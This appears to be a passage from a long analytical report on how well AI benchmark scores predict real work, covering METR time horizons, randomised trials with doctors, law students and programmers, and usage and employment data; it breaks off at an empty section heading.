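The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. That holds for METR's software tasks overall, but not for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game. They need only minutes for some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The Center decided not to calculate time horizons from the index.

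Office work seems to fit the assumption only a little better. For the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. The tasks came from the O\*NET database, which OpenAI also used for GDPval. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as evidence that human time poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of jobs.

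The study's title refers to two ways AI might spread through work. In a crashing wave, models suddenly become able to do a narrow set of tasks, while in a rising tide they gradually improve at almost everything. Mertens and colleagues found mostly a rising tide. On METR's curve, a crashing wave would appear as a steep slope, with tasks of a given length going from nearly impossible to routine as the models' time horizon passes that length. A rising tide would appear as a shallow slope, because success rises slowly at every length.

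When the slope is very shallow, a time horizon is almost meaningless. Under the formula, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ were 0.1 for the MIT tasks. A 60% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half would then imply a 50% horizon of about 86 hours, and a 70% success rate would imply about 7,200 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. An ordinary improvement of ten points would therefore multiply the horizon by roughly 80.

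The MIT study's and METR's results are similar for 90-minute tasks. Assuming a typical slope for the curve relating success rate to task length, GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 implies a success rate of 55% to 60% at that length. The results differ mainly in how success rates change as tasks get longer or shorter, and this difference has several likely causes.

The mix of work is one factor that can affect how well task length predicts difficulty. METR's tasks are mostly technical and involve text and code, so a longer task is often more of the same kind of work. The Remote Labor Index mixes trades that differ greatly in how well models do them, which can hide the effect of length. For example, models could do better on long projects overall, even if longer projects were harder within each trade, because more of the long projects were coding and models were better at coding.

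| Invented success rates | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Music transcription | 2% | 1% |
| Coding | 30% | 20% |
| All projects, if 80% of short ones and 20% of long ones are music | 7.6% | 16.2% |

The index has too few successes to test this explanation. Even Claude Fable 5 succeeded on fewer than two projects per category on average. Its success rate is also so low that it couldn't fall much on longer projects.

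The choice of tasks also affects how well human time appears to predict difficulty. METR deliberately included very short tasks, so its set runs from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Almost any measure of difficulty will separate a multiple-choice question from a day of programming. Over a narrower range, human time can fail to predict difficulty even on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relation between human time and difficulty instead of assuming a straight line, and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. The MIT researchers kept only tasks that a language model could attempt using text, which removes many of the obstacles that make a job hard for a model, however long the job takes a person.

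Grading probably adds to the difference. A METR task ends in an automatic check, and a single mistake in eight hours of programming can make the program fail it. The MIT study forecasts that by 2030 models will complete most text tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time. By that standard a long report can contain several weak paragraphs and still pass, so extra length lowers the success rate less.

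### Whose working time

METR's figures are based on how long tasks take testers who have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project. In legal work, the equivalent would be closer to the time taken by a temporary lawyer who has never seen the file than by an associate who knows the client. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

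If that ratio applied everywhere, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take an experienced insider 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR accepts this point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. On the internal software changes, the agents' success matched their time horizons when METR used the contractors' times, but not when it used the maintainers'.

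METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January set, often because nobody had finished the task, so it used an expert's estimate of the time. METR calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose recorded times are too high, so horizons near the top of the range tend to be too long. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

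Another error has the opposite effect, making time horizons too short, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. In one of its main groups of tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than someone who finished in four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase and METR's 30% reduction would roughly offset each other, but they come from separate analyses and may not apply equally to every model.

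The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling times would be wrong if the error depended on the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Their times would then be too short for a typical expert, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

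### Tidy tasks and real requests

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. A program has to be able to mark them, so they can't depend on a client's taste or a colleague's cooperation. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they had improved at about the same pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

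That is a reasonable defence of the trend, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside AI companies looks very different. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's results to the strongest models of 1 September 2026, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal data support a horizon of about 12 minutes of human work and Google's about nine minutes, so Naam's extended METR figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

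Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's measured 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon has usually been a fifth as long or less. That would make it five and a half hours at most, which is still up to 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap must come from requests that depend on knowledge of the company or don't say clearly what the person wants, and a few requests may have been impossible. The internal data are strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job that someone can give a model at work, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

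### The top of the scale

The newest models have the least reliable horizons because only a few tasks are long enough to challenge them, and the times for those tasks are the most likely to be guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the fall mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

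The shape of the curve can also produce strange results. When METR took Opus 4.6's data and changed every failure on a task of under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The standard curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so fitting the real failures flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tried several other curves and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. It pointed out that the results mostly stayed inside its published intervals, but that is partly because the intervals are so wide.

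Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch also means that equal steps on the chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling.

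Among longer tasks, difficulty for AI could level off again or rise steeply as human time increases. If 30-hour tasks were no harder for AI than 10-hour ones, a model could triple its horizon with a small improvement. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans whenever someone adds longer tasks to a test, and reading the horizons alongside that plot.

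## Trials with people who use AI

A benchmark gives the model a complete request and scores its answer. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads its answer and chooses what to do next, and the result depends on all three steps. A randomised trial can test these steps together. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. The groups should be alike on average, so a large difference between their results probably comes from the AI.

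### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They collected the data in autumn 2024, released a preprint in April 2025 and published the paper in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

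Participants in three of the groups used a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
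| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response. Overall, people chose it 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On the trial's web page, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results for naming conditions support that, but those for choosing a response,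 which probably matters more to a patient, show only that the chatbots didn't help.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions raised the chance of being marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of response doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option, and the gap was much smaller there.

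### Where the information was lost

The table shows two losses of similar size. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% in conversation. Participants then left at least half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers.

The first loss happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of these the participant added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

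In the headache scenario, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present the different advice as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model's mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how quickly the headache had started. Other mistakes did not depend on what the participant said. In one conversation, the model gave someone in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

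The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The chatbots had not made clear which conditions fitted.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

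Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted these failures. They found 236 medical exam questions in the MedQA collection that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, and compared the models' scores on them with the participants' results. The models usually passed, but the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%.

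This is strong evidence that an exam score can't be taken as users' success rate. It is weaker evidence about whether models with better exam scores help people more, because the trial had only three models. The trial mostly compared scenarios, to see whether people did better on a condition such as gallstones when the model scored higher on questions about it. Some scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus), so their scores vary a lot by chance, which weakens any correlation.

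The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, a common way of making a benchmark more realistic. GPT-4o played the patient and asked each of the three chatbots for help ten times per scenario. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right response 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

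The simulated results were a poor predictor of which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated accuracy in choosing a response was ten percentage points higher, real accuracy was only two to three points higher on average, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. A language model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than a worried person does, which would remove the problem the simulation was supposed to test.

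The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each, so real patients might try harder, or might do worse under stress. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but they don't assume that higher exam scores will lead to better results with users, and the trial gives no reason to assume it.

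### Doctors with and without a model

Experts should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with 50 US doctors at the end of 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have trained on them.

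For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone, given instructions the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

Doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though the model alone did much better than they did. The trial doesn't explain why. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers proposed explanations including poor instructions to the model, sticking to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but nobody tested them. The marking scheme may also have contributed, because it gave points for written reasons, which a model produces much faster than a doctor with ten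 minutes per case.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a second trial, which tested decisions about treating and managing patients. Such decisions often have no single right answer. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored roughly six percentage points higher than those without. That gain is compatible with the first trial's result, which had a 95% confidence interval from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. Goh and colleagues had designed the first trial to detect a difference of eight points, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

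GPT-4 scored 92% on cases in which clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the important findings, so its score does not show that doctors should leave diagnosis to it. Goh and colleagues point out that the cases did not test interviewing a patient or collecting the data. The information gathered in those steps is what was missing in the Oxford trial.

### Law students

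Legal tasks have produced better results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues had law students do six tasks typical of junior lawyers. The students used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, Vincent AI (which retrieves documents from a legal database), or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they made students significantly more productive on five of the six tasks. An earlier trial with GPT-4 found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality.

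Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material, while those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. The law partner probably would not have learned of this difference from a bar exam, because candidates answer from memory or from a file supplied with the task and never have to search for cases. The gains may be larger than in diagnosis because so much legal work is writing. A student can edit a useful draft, whereas a doctor given a diagnosis still has to decide whether to believe it. But the students had no clients and no history with a case, both of which affect how useful a draft is.

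### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR tested 16 programmers doing their own work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

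Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The 19% is adjusted for task difficulty. The raw difference was 34%, but by chance the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions of how long they would take. The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

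Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers wrote less code and searched for less information, but spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that weren't available to the AI. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Associates at a law firm could be just as confident, and just as wrong, that a tool saves them time.

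METR's own measurements of the models make the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about 50 minutes is based on how long tasks take people new to a project. The tasks in the trial took insiders two hours on average, and would probably have taken newcomers several times as long, so most were probably far beyond what the model could finish alone. As with GDPval, trying a model first slows people down if its work rarely passes review.

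Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well help. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about this experiment, and a different group of programmers could get a very different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, programmers using AI in repeats of the experiment could take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI.

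AI progressed quickly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant found it plausible that AI slowed developers down in early 2025, but much harder to believe that the models available a few months later did.

### The follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

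| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

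A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants hold back the few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so it saves 4.4 of the 20 hours, or 22%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%.

The measurements had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

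METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. That is likely true of time, but saving time isn't the same as producing more value. Programmers with AI choose different work, including tasks that suit AI and that they might otherwise never have done. If nobody would have spent 20 hours building a feature, building it in two hours with AI doesn't save the project 18 hours.

### Comparing two models on one task

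One way around this problem is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training).

People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back a task. But the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

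A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't mean the work was 1.8 times as good. Improvements to a program usually get harder to find, so the last hours add little. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes to run at first, and people with Opus 4.6 cut that to 22 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 20 minutes after eight. If people with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, although their script is only two minutes quicker at that point. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the script and show at once whether a change has worked.

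A less controlled comparison found almost no difference between two models. When US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable on 12 June 2026, programmers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, until 1 July. Projects accepted their work at almost the same rate as before, according to a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard described in Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so a smaller difference is expected. Acceptance also depends on how fast other people review the work, which a better model may not affect. Both findings could be right if a better model speeds up one part of the job but something else limits the overall pace.

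### The price of a trial

In Kane's terms, a trial tests the extrapolation from a score to real work. It also compares results with and without AI, which people need in order to decide whether to use it. A trial can show that a capable model makes no difference or does harm, as when chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than people with a search engine. A benchmark that tests the model alone can't show this, however realistic its tasks are.

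However, trials are too slow to keep up with the models. The Oxford trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* 16 months after the last participant finished, and Goh's doctors used GPT-4 ten months before their results appeared. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes repeating a smaller test for every new model, using 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. It estimates the cost at around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. The test would save money by estimating only once how long the tasks take without AI.

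Trials also have to be large to detect modest effects. Suppose the law partner wants to know whether a model shortens research. Each request goes at random to an associate with the model or one without it. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of working time, and $\delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the typical times in the two groups. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in working time, the firm would need about 110 requests per group to detect a 20% saving, but about 12 to detect a 50% saving. A small firm could therefore find out within a few weeks whether a model halves working time, but it might have switched to a different model by the time it detected a 20% saving.

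Most of these trials measure how well people work with AI's help, so their results don't show how well AI would do the work alone. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. People using AI can also do better than AI alone, since a good editor can fix a draft that no firm could send out as it stood. If the law partner wants to send memos to clients without a lawyer's review, the trial needs a third group of requests that the model handles alone, with lawyers marking all the memos without knowing which group they came from.

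## Records of AI use and employment

If benchmark scores measure readiness for work, people should be giving models the tasks they do well, and firms should be changing whom they hire. Researchers can look for both in AI companies' usage logs, polls of workers and payroll data. These records cover far more people than a randomised trial, but nobody randomly assigned those people to use AI.

### What people delegate

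Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude. For the January edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million records from its API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude matched them to tasks in the O\*NET database and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

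More than 3,000 work tasks appeared in the chats, but ten of them made up 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. According to the March report from Anthropic (2026), the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February, partly because coding work moved to the API. By then, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. A task counted toward that figure if it appeared in as few as 15 conversations in a million.

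Claude judged 67% of the chats successful and 49% of the API records. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more. It crossed 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with METR's time horizon of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chats, success fell more slowly, and the trend would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Chat users can correct Claude as they go, whereas each API record contains one request and one reply. Users also choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they avoid those they expect it to fail, its success rate will be higher than on a random sample of their work.

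Claude's verdicts are less reliable than the counts because it had only the transcripts to judge from. Appel and colleagues compared its verdicts with a researcher's on only a small set of conversations. They also calculated how much of each occupation's working day Claude could do successfully. The share was high for radiologists because Claude seemed to do well at interpreting diagnostic images, but a transcript rarely shows whether a diagnosis was right or whether the person asking was a radiologist.

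Polls can cover AI products from every company. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks. Among people who did each task, the share who used AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software and computer systems. AI usually did only part of the task. It did most or all of the work for 10% of people designing software and systems, and for under 7% of people doing any other task. One in five workers said that AI now handled something they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

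GDPval tests a different way of working, in which the model does the whole task alone. Three months before the poll, GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten the expert in 84.9% of GDPval's comparisons, yet few workers were handing over whole tasks to AI.

### How exposure is calculated

To look for effects on employment, economists first need to know which jobs AI could affect. Most use a measure called *exposure*. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had people and GPT-4 rate O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average:

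$$E=\sum_i \pi_i\,\beta_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its weight, often its share of working time. Suppose a junior lawyer spends 40% of the week drafting (score 1), 30% searching the firm's files (0.5, because the model would need extra software to access them) and 30% with clients (0). The lawyer's exposure is 0.55. If tasks that need extra software scored 0.25 instead, the lawyer's exposure would be 0.475, and a study that counts jobs above 0.5 as exposed would not count this one.

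That choice strongly affects national totals. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied the score and counted US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. They used GPT-4's 2023 ratings and a new set from seven openly available models, weighted to fit observed Claude use.

| Score for tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, new ratings |
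|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (usual choice) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The right score depends on how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet, and no data can settle that. Scores also depend on which set of ratings is used. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in the old set to 0.21 in the new one, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. Exposure is therefore another proxy, an estimate made mostly by language models of what AI could speed up. It doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI for the work or how well the work turns out.

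Anthropic's report on labour market impacts uses "observed exposure", which counts only tasks that people already do with Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations it is 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical measure, which is based on 2023 ratings of whether a model could speed up each task. The two measures aren't independent, because Anthropic leaves out any task that was rated as one a model couldn't speed up. Observed exposure also misses other companies' products. For example, Anthropic has never seen Claude authorise drug refills, a task with the top score in the 2023 ratings, but an AI system from the start-up Doctronic already renews prescriptions in Utah.

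### Employment by age and exposure

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment at 25,000 US firms that use the payroll company ADP. These firms had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The report sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Up to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

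Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 3.8% a year, or about 12% over the whole period, while in the least exposed it grew by 2.0% a year, or about 7%. Young workers also fared worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, but occupations where people work through tasks with it showed no clear pattern.

The sample contains only firms that used ADP throughout the five years, so it misses graduates who joined new companies. Studies of the whole workforce, including those by the Budget Lab at Yale, find little or no link between exposure and employment. Their conflict with the Stanford result is smaller than it seems, because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so a fall in their employment barely changes the total. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but young people were 14%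 less likely to start jobs in those occupations than they were in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

The cause is harder to establish. If AI reduced junior hiring, the fall should be larger at firms that use it. The Stanford researchers cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found this in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate.

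Even a proven effect on hiring would be weak evidence that the test scores reflect AI's ability to do the work. A firm may stop hiring graduates because its managers wrongly expect AI to do their work.

### Why scores have risen faster than economic effects

The Stanford researchers also follow 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was the share of income going to owners of capital, which had been rising long before ChatGPT. Growth in total factor productivity, a common measure of an economy's efficiency, had not changed from its recent level.

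Hong and colleagues call the gap between benchmark scores and economic impact a "productivity paradox". Robert Solow raised the same puzzle about computers in 1987. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) recounts that Erik Brynjolfsson, who now directs the Stanford lab, proposed explanations in 1993, including poor measurement and slow adjustment. Productivity gains appeared in the late 1990s, when firms were also investing heavily in reorganisation and skills.

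One explanation for the present gap is that tests leave out context and judgment. In a spring survey by Anthropic (2026), Claude users most often named these when asked why AI would never be able to do some of their tasks. The share of their work that respondents thought AI could do was about ten percentage points lower among those with at least 15 years' experience than among those in their first year. About 30% of the 9,700 respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the sample does not represent the US workforce. If this explanation is right, the tests are weaker measures of readiness for a job, because their scores can't be extrapolated to the work.

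*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) also attributes the problem to a mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks. Its cheap tests, built around 143 kinds of work activity, predicted GDPval scores by occupation better than general benchmarks did. This shows that scores on tests closer to economic tasks predict each other, but not yet that they predict what firms gain from using AI.

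A test can also be right about every task it covers and still mislead people about the whole job. Appel and colleagues combine the speed-ups $s_i$ on an occupation's tasks as

$$S=\Big(\sum_i \pi_i\,s_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a lawyer spends half the week drafting, which AI makes ten times as fast, and half with clients, which it doesn't change. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the lawyer works 1.8 times as fast overall, the same as doing an unchanged mix of work in 55% of the time. Even instant drafting would only double the speed. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the gain rises to 3.2, because the lawyer can do more drafting in place of other work.

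The researchers first estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying time savings by success rates lowered the estimate to 1.0–1.2 points, and also setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowered it to 0.6–0.8. The estimates assume that the models and the way people use them stay as they were in November 2025. Bottlenecks like these make a drafting test's score less reliable as a forecast of a lawyer's output, but not as a measure of drafting.

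Work that is nearly right still needs a person to fix it, which is a weakness of partial-credit scores, such as the 65% on Epoch AI's own tasks, but less so of tests that fail any unusable work. In the July poll, however, workers used 66% of AI output with minor edits at most, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. When AI did part of a task, they still reported saving time on just 37% of tasks, and about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved, so repairs are probably not the main reason for the lost time.

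Checking the work of AI agents may take much of employees' time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

If firms are slow to adapt, the tests may still be sound, and gains should be largest where people have adapted most. There is some evidence of this. At Anthropic, the same employees produced more as they adopted new tools, and the company hired a smaller share of junior technical staff. But few firms are so well placed to use AI, and more code per person isn't necessarily more value. People who had used Claude for at least six months also succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users, or three to four points when Anthropic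 compared similar tasks. Some of that difference may be because people who got poor results had stopped using Claude.

A gap caused by late statistics wouldn't be evidence against the tests either. Stanford's payroll data end in April 2026, when OpenAI published GPT-5.5's GDPval result, so they can't show what firms did with that model or any later one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that productivity figures can miss improvements in quality and convenience. But in the July poll, workers reported directly on their own time, and most tasks done with partial help from AI had not become faster. Late data can't explain that, so some of the gap must come from the work itself, through missing context, checking or poor use of the tools. The poll can't separate these causes.

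### Supervised practice in Utah

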